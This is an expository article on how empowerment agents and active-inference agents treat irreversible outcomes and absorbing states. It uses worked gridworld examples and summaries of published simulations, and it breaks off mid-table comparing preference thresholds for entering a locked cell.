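# Irreversible outcomes and the preservation of options in empowerment agents and active inference agents

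## The two objectives, and what makes a state or an action final

Empowerment and active inference are theories of how an animal, a robot or a simulated agent can decide what to do without a reward written for each task. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later perceive. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general-purpose guide to behaviour, in which the agent heads for states where the measure is high. Active inference comes from neuroscience, where it began as an attempt to explain how living things stay within the conditions they can survive. An active inference agent has a probability distribution that encodes its preferences, and it picks actions that it predicts will bring the world into line with that distribution while keeping its observations informative. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained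 entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats both as forms of intrinsic motivation, which comes from the agent's own make-up rather than from learned links between actions and rewards.

Empowerment agents and active inference agents can act differently when an outcome is irreversible. Suppose each agent stands in front of a door that leads into a bare cell and locks permanently behind whoever goes through it. The empowerment agent compares how many different futures it could bring about on each side, and in the cell it could bring about only one. The active inference agent compares what it predicts on each side with what it prefers. If its preferences assign the cell a high enough probability, it may go in even though it can't get out. Making this comparison rigorous requires exact definitions of both objectives and a careful definition of "final".

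### The common setting

Both agents act in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability p(s′|s,a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

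Often the agent cannot see the whole state. It then receives an observation o, whose probability p(o|s) depends on the hidden state s, and maintains a belief, a probability distribution over possible hidden states. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) uses the example of a T-maze. The agent starts at the centre, and a reward lies in the left or right arm. The agent always sees its own location, but it does not know which arm holds the reward until it visits a cue elsewhere in the maze or tries an arm.

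A designer must also decide how much the distant future counts. This is usually done with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives an outcome t steps away γᵗ times the weight of an immediate one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) sets γ to 0.99 for its active inference agent, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps. If an agent enters a state it can never leave and receives a penalty of 1 at every step, the discounted total is also 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

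### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Both objectives use three quantities from information theory. The entropy of a random variable X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone has looked:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely outcomes have two bits, and a certain outcome has zero. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of that number.

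Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions control what happens, so variation the agent can't control doesn't add to it. If someone sets a working light switch by tossing a coin, the switch and the lamp share one bit of information. If the wire is cut and the lamp flickers at random, the lamp still has one bit of entropy, but it shares no information with the switch.

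The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)]

D(Q‖P) is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of its arguments. If Q gives two outcomes even odds and P gives them 99 to 1, then D(Q‖P) is 1.61 nats while D(P‖Q) is only 0.64. When Q is certain of a single outcome x, the sum reduces to −ln P(x). The divergence is then 0.69 nats if x has probability one half under P, 4.6 if it has probability one in a hundred, and infinite if P rules it out.

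As Kiefer explains, the mutual information I(X; Y) is the divergence of p(y|x) from the overall distribution p(y), averaged over x.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues saw a common pattern in animals striving for dominance, people striving for money, and Othello players, who should, other things being equal, prefer positions that leave them more legal moves. Being able to do many things is useful to someone who does not yet know what to aim for. They wanted a single quantity that would measure how many options an agent has, whatever its body and environment, and they took one from information theory.

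In that theory a sender transmits a signal over a noisy channel to a receiver. The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information between signal sent and signal received that any way of choosing signals could achieve. Klyubin and colleagues cast the agent as the sender and its own sensors, some steps later, as the receiver. The signal is a sequence of n actions, written Aⁿ, and what arrives is the sensor reading S′ after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel when the agent starts from s:

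Empₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S′)

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. An agent with a hundred different actions that all look the same in their effects has an empowerment of zero. One that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has one bit.

Empowerment measures potential because it is a maximum over possible distributions of actions. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, the distribution that achieves this maximum does not describe how the agent behaves. The agent calculates its empowerment in each state and goes to the state where it is highest, but need never use the options available there. Klyubin and colleagues summarize the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

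In a deterministic world the formula becomes very simple. Anyone who knows the action sequence also knows the outcome, so H(S′|Aⁿ) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). That entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. The agent could always arrange this by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among them at random. Therefore

Empₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinct states reachable from s in n steps).

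On an endless grid, an agent that can stand still or step in any of four directions can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. At n = 5, its 3,125 possible action sequences lead to only 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers the empowerment of nearby cells to as little as 5.86 bits. A box the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because an outcome now includes the box's position as well as the agent's. But if the agent cannot perceive the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent can sense as well as what it can affect. An agent that ruined something it could not sense would lose no empowerment, as long as the damage did not change which outcomes it could later bring about and perceive.

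Counting reachable states measures empowerment only when there is no noise. If every action sends the agent to one of five cells at random, the agent can reach five states but has zero empowerment, because its choice of action doesn't affect where it lands. When actions partly determine the outcome, the iterative Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity.

Events after the nth step, including the loss of options, don't affect the empowerment value. Raising n requires much more computation, because the number of action sequences multiplies with each added step. On a five-by-five grid with five actions, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stopped at n = 5 and judged that n = 10 would take too much computation. The standard definition also assumes open-loop plans, in which the sequence of actions is fixed in advance regardless of what the agent observes along the way. Salge and colleagues expected that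 letting later actions respond to observations would make little difference in most settings, but they left the question to future work.

### Expected free energy

Unlike an empowerment agent, an active inference agent needs a preference prior P in addition to its model of the world. This prior is a probability distribution over states or observations, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes how it takes the place of a reward function. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), designers generally specify it in advance by concentrating probability on some states at the expense of others. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives human body temperature as an example of a preference fixed from birth, with a distribution that peaks narrowly around 37 degrees Celsius.

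In the usual simulations, the agent forecasts what will happen with a model separate from P, so calling P a "prior" can mislead newcomers. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the two strictly apart, but Kiefer notes that some formulations use a single model for both roles.

To judge a plan π, a sequence of future actions, the agent first predicts the states Q(s|π) to which the plan would lead. The expected free energy of a single future step is then

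G(π) = D(Q(s|π)‖P(s)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

where E stands for the average over the predicted states. The first term is the risk and the second the ambiguity. On the common assumption that the steps can be scored one by one, the figure for the whole plan is the sum over its steps. The agent favours plans with low G, typically choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(−G). A plan one nat cheaper than its rival is then 2.7 times as likely to win. An added parameter, the inverse temperature, sharpens the choice until the agent simply takes the plan with the lowest G.

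Risk measures how far the predicted states diverge from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uninformative the observations in those states would be. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares minimizing ambiguity to looking for lost keys under the streetlight because it is easy to see there, whether or not the keys are likely to be there.

Risk and empowerment use the same divergence in opposite ways. An empowerment agent seeks states where the outcomes of its different actions diverge as much as possible from their own average, which depends on the agent's abilities. An active inference agent tries to make its predicted outcomes diverge as little as possible from P, which is set by whoever wrote the preferences.

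Expected free energy has a second form, which takes a few lines to derive. Put the preferences on observations instead of states. The risk is then D(Q(o|π)‖P(o)), which splits into −H(Q(o|π)) − E[ln P(o)]. Add the ambiguity. Its entropy and the entropy of the predicted observations combine into the mutual information between hidden states and observations, with a minus sign, and the result is

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − I(S; O)

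The first term contains the expected log preference, which acts like a reward. The second contains the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. In the T-maze, an agent that begins with even odds on left and right gains one bit, or 0.69 nats, by visiting the cue. If the agent is still learning the rules of its world, a further term, called novelty, rewards plans that help it learn them, as in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026). Novelty is zero if the agent already knows the rules.

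Preferences over states and preferences over observations can give different objectives. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues show that if the preferences assume the same link between states and observations as the world model, the version with risk over states is never smaller than the version with risk over observations. The two are equal when each observation identifies the state. When observations do not identify the state, a designer can specify preferences over observations that no preferences over states could produce. In the paper's example, the first of two observations has probability 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other. No mixture of the states can make that observation more likely than 0.6, so no preferences over states can produce a preference of 0.8 for it. Champion and colleagues add that the literature has a derivation for the version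 over states, whereas the version over observations rests on its intuitive appeal.

Active inference agents minimize variational free energy when they update their beliefs. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) argues that expected free energy, despite its name, is not the expected value of this quantity. The field generally adopts the formula for expected free energy as a definition because it is naturally read as a mixture of goals and information. Arguments about what such an agent will do when faced with an irreversible choice therefore have to start from the formula itself, and their conclusions may differ between versions of it.

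One feature of the formula deserves a closer look, because it seems to bring the two objectives together. If the agent sees the state directly, ambiguity vanishes and what remains is

G(π) = −H(Q(s|π)) − E[ln P(s)]

An agent that minimizes this favours a high entropy of predicted states, H(Q(s|π)). Champion and colleagues say this term keeps options open, but it measures how widely chance scatters the results of a single plan, so it is high for a spin of a roulette wheel. In a deterministic world each plan has exactly one result, so the entropy is zero and each step contributes only −ln P(s), where s is the state the agent will be in. The expression does not include the number of other states the agent could reach from there.

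The same point bears on a claim Kiefer quotes from earlier work, that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky. The two objectives are related, since without preferences, expected free energy rewards mutual information between states and observations, much as empowerment rewards it between actions and observations. But in a deterministic world that the agent fully observes, equal risk gives an active inference agent no reason to pick one plan over another, while empowerment still differs from state to state.

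### Four senses of "final"

An absorbing state is one that every action leads back to with probability one. A robot vacuum cleaner that has fallen downstairs and landed on its back is in such a state if the model includes only its own actions, since running its wheels won't turn it over. If the model also includes its owner, who could pick it up, the state is not absorbing. The arms of the T-maze in van Oostrum and colleagues are a clearer example. Inside an arm, the agent still has all four of its moves, but none of them has any effect. Its observations can still vary in an absorbing state. In the arm with the reward, the agent observes the reward 98% of the time and its cue reading is left or right at random, but its actions influence neither observation.

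A closed set of states is one that the agent cannot leave once it has entered, though it may still move between the states inside. When a flood carries a fish from a river into a pond with no outlet, the fish can swim anywhere in the pond but cannot return to the river. An absorbing state is a closed set with a single member.

An action is irreversible if no later actions can restore the earlier state. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on what the description of the state includes. Even cracking an egg is reversible if the state records only the number of eggs in the kitchen, since someone can buy another. If the state includes the date and time, every action is irreversible. Designers who penalize an agent for side effects, meaning changes its task did not call for, must also decide what the state includes.

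In a deterministic world, an action is irreversible exactly when it takes the agent from outside a closed set into it, where a closed set is one that no action leads out of. The states the agent can still reach after an irreversible action form such a set, because anything reachable from one of them is also in the set. The state the agent came from is not in it. Conversely, an agent that enters a closed set from outside can never return to the state it left. The set may be a single cell or nearly the whole world, so knowing only that an action is irreversible gives little indication of how much the agent has given up.

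An agent loses options when it can reach fewer distinct outcomes than before within a chosen number of steps. This loss is a matter of degree, and it can be temporary. Someone who lends out their car for the weekend loses options on Friday evening and gets them back on Monday.

An action can be irreversible without reducing options in this sense. Suppose an endless building has two doors leading onward from every room, each door locks behind the visitor, and no two routes ever meet. The visitor can never go back, but exactly 2ⁿ rooms lie n steps ahead of every room, so n-step empowerment is always n bits. Conversation is a little like this, since nobody can unsay a sentence but there is usually as much left to say as before. Some irreversible actions even add options at short range. For example, breaking the seal on a new toolkit can't be undone, but it brings every tool one step closer.

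Options can also shrink temporarily even when every move is reversible. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment across a ten-by-ten maze in which the agent can always retrace its steps. One-step empowerment ranges from 1 bit, where the agent can stay put or leave by the only opening, to 2.32 bits, where it can stay put or move in any of four directions. An agent that walks into a dead end has fewer options until it walks back out.

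In a finite, deterministic world where the agent could have stayed where it was, an irreversible action always reduces the number of states it can reach over a long enough horizon. Any state it can reach after the action was also reachable before, by taking that same action, but it can no longer return to the state it left. Whether n-step empowerment reflects this loss depends on n and on how many new states the action brings within n steps.

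### The example world

A world with four locations is enough to work through both objectives by hand. Hall H has side room A on the left and side room B on the right. A one-way door leads from the hall into cell G. The agent has four actions (stay, left, right and enter), and the table shows where each one leads.

| From | stay | left | right | enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | A | B | G |
| A | A | A | H | A |
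| B | B | H | B | B |
| G | G | G | G | G |

The world is deterministic, and the agent always sees where it is. All four actions are available everywhere, but in each side room only one has any effect. Right leads from A back to the hall, and left leads back from B. In G, no action has any effect.

G is therefore an absorbing state, and it is the only closed set apart from the world as a whole. Entering G from the hall is the only irreversible action. The side rooms are dead ends, but the agent can leave them. From A, it can step back into the hall and then choose either B or G. If G had a second cell next to it, with free passage between the two, the pair would be a closed set without an absorbing state, and entering it from the hall would be just as irreversible.

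In a world this plain, both formulas are simple enough to work out on paper. Empowerment becomes the logarithm of the number of locations the agent can reach in n steps, which the table determines for every starting point and every n. Expected free energy loses its ambiguity term and becomes the sum of −ln P(s) over the locations a plan passes through. Computing that sum also requires choosing probabilities for H, A, B and G that add up to one, and the lock on the door does not determine how large P(G) should be.

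## Empowerment in and near an absorbing state

An empowerment agent can evaluate cell G from the transition table alone, whereas an active inference agent first needs someone to choose a value for P(G). An absorbing state always has zero empowerment.

### Why the value is zero

Suppose s is an absorbing state. Every action in s leads back to s with probability one, so every sequence of two actions does too, and so on for any number of actions. The outcome S′ is therefore s whatever the agent does. A variable with only one possible value has zero entropy, and mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the outcome:

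0 ≤ I(Aⁿ; S′) ≤ H(S′) = 0

This is true for every probability distribution over action sequences, so the maximum is zero and Empₙ(s) = 0 for every n. Letting the agent adjust its later actions to what it observes makes no difference, since no action changes where it ends up.

The result also holds when observations vary, as they do in the rewarded arm of the T-maze. The observations have the same distribution after every action sequence, so the mutual information between action sequences and observations is again zero.

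A state with zero empowerment need not be absorbing. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) computes one-step empowerment for the sites of a magnetic lattice, each of which can flip its spin up or down. If a site has two neighbours pointing up and two pointing down, flipping its own spin does not change what it senses. Its channel then has only one output, so its empowerment is zero until one of the neighbours flips.

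In their introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with the agent's death and conclude that maximizing empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying. This drive is limited, because zero, the lowest possible value, is only two bits below the empowerment of a state with four options. Suppose the agent in hall H finds a lever that sends it to G half the time and otherwise to a place where it can choose among 32 outcomes, which gives it 5 bits. An agent that maximizes the average empowerment of its next state gets 2.5 bits by pulling the lever and 2 by leaving it alone, so it accepts an even chance of permanently losing all its options.

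### Scores for the example world

The scores below come from counting the locations the agent can reach from each starting point. The last two columns give the values for a world without the door, where "enter" does nothing.

| Location | One step | Two or more steps | One step, no door | Two or more steps, no door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| A | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
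| B | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| G | 0 | 0 | – | – |

A greedy agent looks one move ahead and picks the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. With one-step empowerment, it stays in the hall, or walks there if it starts in a side room. With a longer horizon, it is indifferent between H, A and B, because it can reach all four locations from any of them within the horizon. It does not enter G at any horizon.

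A slightly larger trap would be harder to recognize. If G had a second cell and the agent could move freely between the two, one-step empowerment in either cell would be 1 bit, the same as in room A. The agent would need a two-step measure to distinguish G from room A.

The door raises the hall's empowerment from log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to 2 bits. It leads to a cell that the agent will never choose to enter, but entering counts as an option until the agent does it. Given two otherwise identical halls, an empowerment agent picks the one with the trap. Thirteen such doors, each with its own action and its own cell, would raise the hall's empowerment to 4 bits.

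In a deterministic world this preference does little damage, because the greedy agent never goes through the door by accident. It matters more if the agent can slip or someone else can push it.

### Two effective choices, one of them final

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) works through an example with two actions, A and D, and three states, of which state 3 is absorbing. It compares empowerment with a simpler quantity, the mutual information between actions and outcomes when the agent picks every action sequence with equal probability. The reported figures are exponentials of the values in nats, so they can be read as effective numbers of choices. A figure of 1 means the agent has no influence, and 2 corresponds to one bit.

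| State and measure | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, uniform actions | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| State 1, empowerment | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2, uniform actions | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 2, empowerment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3, both measures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State 3 has an effective number of 1 at every horizon, as the proof requires. In state 2, empowerment stays at two choices while the uniform measure decays towards one. Assuming that one action keeps the agent in state 2 and the other sends it to state 3 reproduces the published values for state 2 to within 0.01. Under this assumption, only one of the 32 possible sequences of five actions leaves the agent in state 2, and the other 31 end in state 3. An agent that picks a sequence at random will therefore almost certainly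 end in state 3, so observing the outcome reveals very little about which sequence it chose.

Channel capacity doesn't decay with the horizon, since the agent can choose the distribution over action sequences. It can put probability one half on the single sequence that stays and the other half on one or more of the sequences that leave. Both outcomes are then equally likely, so the capacity is one bit at any horizon. Jung and colleagues make the same point with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. A uniform distribution over the actions gives about 0.05 nats, while empowerment gives 0.69 nats, the correct value for two distinct choices.

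Jung and colleagues count this as an advantage of empowerment, and it is one for finding out what an agent could do. But the two choices in state 2 are to stay put forever or to end up in the absorbing state. Empowerment gives a state where 31 of 32 plans are fatal the same score as a state with two safe alternatives. The uniform measure would at least reflect how easily an agent could enter the absorbing state by accident.

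### A one-way door worth taking

The agent avoids G because nothing can happen there. Suppose that G is instead an annex of 16 cells, which the agent can also never leave. Each cell has a two-digit label using the digits 1 to 4, and the four actions are numbered 1 to 4. Inside the annex, each action moves the agent to the cell whose label is formed by dropping the first digit of the current label and adding the action's number at the end. From cell 12, action 3 leads to cell 23, and action 4 then leads to cell 34. Two actions replace both digits, so the agent can get from any cell to any of the 16 in exactly two steps, and two-step empowerment is 4 bits throughout the annex.

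If the door from the hall opens onto cell 12, an agent in H can reach eight locations in two steps: H, A, B, cell 12 and the four cells next to it. This gives H an empowerment of 3 bits, the most that any choice of entrance allows. The side rooms have 2 bits each. A greedy agent with a two-step measure therefore goes through the door and never returns to the hall. Empowerment penalizes a loss of control, and it penalizes an irreversible step only when that step causes such a loss.

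*General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2013) simulates a similar choice. The agent starts on top of a wall between two rooms. It can drop into either room but cannot climb back up, and if it tries to move north or south it stays where it is. The agent uses soft-horizon empowerment, a variant in which it selects a plan of n steps after estimating how much influence it would have over m further steps. With n and m both set to 2, the agent came off the wall in all 1,000 runs, about half the time on each side. The researchers then added a 50% chance in each run that the agent's controls would be rotated in the eastern room, so that, for instance, trying to go north would move it south. The agent still took an irreversible step in every run, but now always into the western room, where it would have more control.

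A longer horizon can reverse the decision about the annex. In three steps an agent in the hall can reach all 19 locations, worth 4.25 bits, while an agent in the annex can still reach only 16, worth 4 bits, so the greedy agent now stays in the hall. The difference is small, though, and the agent would go through the door if the designer added any other motive for entering worth more than a quarter of a bit. If the annex were endless, with four new cells leading on from every cell, the agent would enter it at every horizon of two steps or more.

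The definition of an outcome also matters here. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures empowerment over the whole path of states instead of only the last one, and lets each action respond to what has happened so far. If the agent reaches an absorbing state early, the paper repeats that state to fill the rest of the path. An agent that starts in an absorbing state therefore has only one possible path, so its empowerment is still zero. In a deterministic world, this empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths.

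In the 16-cell annex, an agent starting from cell 12 can take 16 different paths in two steps and 64 in three. From the hall, it can take 12 and 40. The gap keeps growing because every action in the annex opens a new path, while most actions in the side rooms do nothing. An agent that counts paths therefore goes through the door at any horizon of two or more steps, even where an agent that counts final locations would stay.

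### Beyond the horizon

Suppose the annex floods ten steps after the agent enters, leaving it stuck in a single cell. Two-step empowerment at the entrance is still 4 bits, because the flood comes after the two steps it covers, so the two-step agent enters as readily as before. Eight steps later, every plan it can consider ends in the same cell, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

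An empowerment agent can also miss a small risk that recurs at every step. If the agent in the original hall has a 1% chance of stumbling into G whenever it chooses to stay, go left or go right, its one-step empowerment falls only from 2 bits to 1.94. It therefore still prefers this hall to a safe one without a door, where its empowerment is 1.58 bits. An agent that tries to stay in the risky hall has a 63% chance of being in G within 100 steps.

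*Channels That Die* (2011) proves that a communication channel has zero capacity if it works until some random moment and then fails for good, even if it is working at the start. Capacity here is a rate over an unlimited number of uses, and the channel has already failed for almost all of them. By this standard the hall with the slippery floor would score zero, since the agent is sure to fall into G eventually if it keeps trying to stay. The n-step measure gives the hall a nearly maximal score because it stops after n steps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects more generally that empowerment misses important non-local information about an agent's control over its environment.

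A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but the computation needed to enumerate action sequences usually keeps it short. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses a horizon of five steps for a grid of four rooms, where an agent in the middle of a room has nine actions and so 59,049 possible sequences. Anthony and colleagues describe one shortcut, which extends the plans a step at a time and keeps only as many as there are distinct outcomes, so the computation grows with the number of states instead of the number of sequences.

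Salge and colleagues point out another difficulty with long horizons. With 100 steps, an agent in a ten-by-ten maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment and the measure gives the agent no direction. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent finds no structure in its world. This flattening is useful for spotting irreversible losses, however, because it removes temporary differences in empowerment and leaves those that come from closed sets of states. In the example world, one-step empowerment is lower in the side rooms, which the agent can leave, and in G, which it can't. With two or more steps, only G has lower empowerment than the rest.

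### When an ending restores options

Whether an ending counts as a loss depends on what follows it in the model. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for the taxi problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A taxi moves around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked locations and delivers them to another. It has six actions, and each movement has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination together define 500 states.

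Empowerment was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. Across the plotted states, it ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It also rose wherever a passenger was waiting, because picking up the passenger was an extra way to affect the world. With a passenger on board, empowerment rose around the destination, and the relative gain was larger. A successful delivery ends the episode, and the simulation then returns the taxi to the centre with a new passenger. Delivery therefore adds one more reachable outcome and moves the taxi to a position with many options.

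If the designers had instead made the delivered state absorbing, the cells near the destination would still gain empowerment from it, just as hall H gains from the door to G, because delivering the passenger would still be a distinct outcome. But the delivered state itself would have zero empowerment, so a greedy taxi would drive up to the destination and never let the passenger out. The two versions differ only in a line of code that sets what happens after the episode ends. Many simulations restart automatically when an agent fails, and a designer who includes the restart in the agent's model may teach the agent that failing is a way to get back to the middle of the board.

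### Avoiding death without a penalty

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) tests empowerment in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, take or place a block in any of the six adjacent positions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It has an exact model of the world.

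For each possible action, the agent estimates the 15-step empowerment of the resulting state, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, too many to check, so the agent tries 1,000 at random and counts the different locations where they end. Blocks affect the count only by helping or obstructing the agent's movement.

The researchers then added lava. An agent next to a lava block dies, and from then on its commands to move have no effect. The world keeps changing, but the agent's location is fixed, so its empowerment is zero. The researchers did not penalize the agent for dying or instruct it to avoid lava.

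In one experiment, a stream of lava cuts the agent off from most of its world. Nearly all agents began by building a bridge over it, usually with a block taken from one step away from the stream, since removing one from the edge would have been fatal. The agent compares only the states one action ahead. According to Salge and colleagues, the bridge came from a series of small gains, in which carrying a block adds options and placing it over the lava adds more.

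In another experiment, lava spreads from one corner every five turns until it threatens to cover the whole surface. None of the agents died in about 50 trials. Most often, they placed a block as an island and stood on it. Some instead dug a cave and sealed the top, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. Agents in caves could have dug through the ceiling and let the lava in, but they estimated the value of doing so as zero and did not.

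This is good evidence that an empowerment agent can protect itself from an absorbing state without a separate rule for each danger. As Salge and colleagues acknowledge, a conventional learner with a large penalty for touching lava would probably avoid it too, though it would have no reason to dig caves or build bridges. The conditions were favourable, however, because the agents knew exactly how the lava would spread, and it spread three times within their 15-step horizon. Even so, the lava had little influence on their behaviour at first, when it cut off only a few locations. They changed course once it began to cut short many of the sequences they sampled. A harder test would have been a danger that showed no sign for longer and then left fewer than 15 steps to escape.

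Random sampling probably helped as well. An agent that tries only 1,000 sequences tends to miss locations that only a few sequences reach, so its estimates favour states where many different plans lead to many different places. Salge and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for the agent to lose access to those places. Sampling also partly restores the caution that an agent using exact channel capacity lacks in state 2 of the three-state example.

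A version of the agent that could not climb was in a situation close to the one in hall H. It stood on a solid layer of earth five blocks deep and could dig down but not get back up. It usually stayed on the surface, where it could reach only nine locations, but its estimate was higher because it also counted most of the positions below, which it never used.

Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative called sustainable empowerment, which counts only those states from which the agent could return to where it started. In the example world, this would exclude G and return the hall's empowerment to 1.58 bits. But it would make the 16-cell annex more tempting, because it would not check whether an agent that had entered the annex could return to the hall. An agent in the hall could no longer count any of the annex, while an agent inside could count all of it, so the comparison would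 be 1.58 bits against 4 at every horizon of two steps or more.

Other block-world agents took irreversible actions. A flying version, which blocks can only obstruct, usually dug down through the middle of its world and destroyed the blocks it removed. This gave the agent more room to move, and its measure did not count the missing blocks as a loss.

### Boxes that can get stuck for good

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but never pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there permanently. Anthony and colleagues built Sokoban levels without target positions for the boxes. The state includes the boxes' positions, so a stuck box reduces the number of states the player can bring about.

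Their larger level has three boxes in awkward positions, and a wrong push can trap any of them permanently. Within 14 steps the player has 268 million action sequences, which lead to 229 different states, and only 13 of the sequences fully free a box. The agent selected four 14-step plans, looking five steps further to estimate the influence it would have afterwards. Over 100 runs, at least one of the selected plans freed the first box 81% of the time, the second 43% and the third 69%. The second box was a special case because 14 steps were not enough to get it all the way out through the doorway. With no goal beyond future influence, the agent found rare sequences that avoid an irreversible mistake, though in 42% of runs it freed fewer than two boxes.

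A smaller level shows how looking further ahead can make an agent put off a commitment. A single box blocked a doorway, and the agent selected two plans of four steps each. When it looked three steps beyond the end of its plans, it nearly always moved the box, either to one side or into the doorway. When it looked five steps beyond, 93% of the plans it selected left the box alone and put the player next to it. From there the player could still push the box either way and could reach 38 outcomes, compared with 31 if it had already cleared the door.

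Anthony and colleagues also tested a pursuit game based on Pac-Man, in which three ghosts chase the player through a maze. A captured player can no longer move. With ordinary empowerment and no steps beyond the plan, the player did not try to escape, and extending its plans from one step to four didn't help. The block-world agent had avoided death because it compared the empowerment of the states its next action would lead to. This player instead chose among plans by how much each contributed to its present empowerment, so capture counted as one more distinguishable outcome. Adding even one step beyond the plan improved survival, and further steps improved it more, because a captured player has no influence over what follows.

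When only one ghost was near, the players that did escape often moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost was directly behind them. Anthony and colleagues explain that a ghost in that position becomes completely predictable, which gives the player more control over what happens next. They add that part of this control is the option to be caught whenever the player chooses.

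## Why an expected-free-energy agent may accept a final state

The player in the pursuit game treated capture as one more option because empowerment does not depend on whether outcomes are good or bad. An active inference agent ranks outcomes by its preference prior P. At the door to cell G, it compares the expected free energy of being in G at every step from then on with that of staying outside.

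### The cost of staying forever

When the agent knows the rules of its world and always sees the state, it has nothing left to learn, and only the risk term of its expected free energy remains. In an absorbing state s, this term is −ln P(s) at every step.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote add up these costs with a Bellman equation, which expresses the total cost from one state in terms of the total cost from the next. Here the next state is the same state, so the total C(s) appears on both sides:

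C(s) = −ln P(s) + γC(s), and therefore C(s) = −ln P(s) / (1 − γ)

In the grid world, an agent that runs out of energy can never move again. If the agent's preferences assign this outcome a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 nats per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted total is about 1,382 nats.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that the preference prior fixes this total, so a designer can't choose it separately. Their main simulations nevertheless use a total of 100, which they chose for the behaviour it produced. By the same formula, 100 corresponds to a preference of 0.37, which is relative to a weight of 1 for each living state and so isn't a probability.

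The formula counts only risk, which is correct when the agent fully observes the world. But in the grid world, an agent that starved away from both food sources would keep receiving two random readings at every step. Under the model's definition, these would add 1.39 nats of ambiguity per step, or 139 nats in total.

The total depends only on the preference for s and the discount factor, not on how many states the agent can no longer reach. With the same P(s), the total is the same for a cell that cuts the agent off from three rooms as for one that cuts it off from three million.

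### A threshold of one quarter

In the example world, suppose the designer gives G a preference of p and divides the remaining 1 − p equally among the hall H and the side rooms A and B. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that recurs at every step adds up to ten times its size. The total penalty is therefore −10 ln p for entering G now and −10 ln [(1 − p)/3] for staying outside forever.

| Preference p for G | Preference for each of H, A and B | Cost of entering | Cost of staying out | Cheaper plan |
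|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 46.05 | 11.09 | Stay out |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 23.03 | 12.04 | Stay out |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 13.86 | 13.86 | Tie |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 12.04 | 14.55 | Enter |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 6.93 | 17.92 | Enter |
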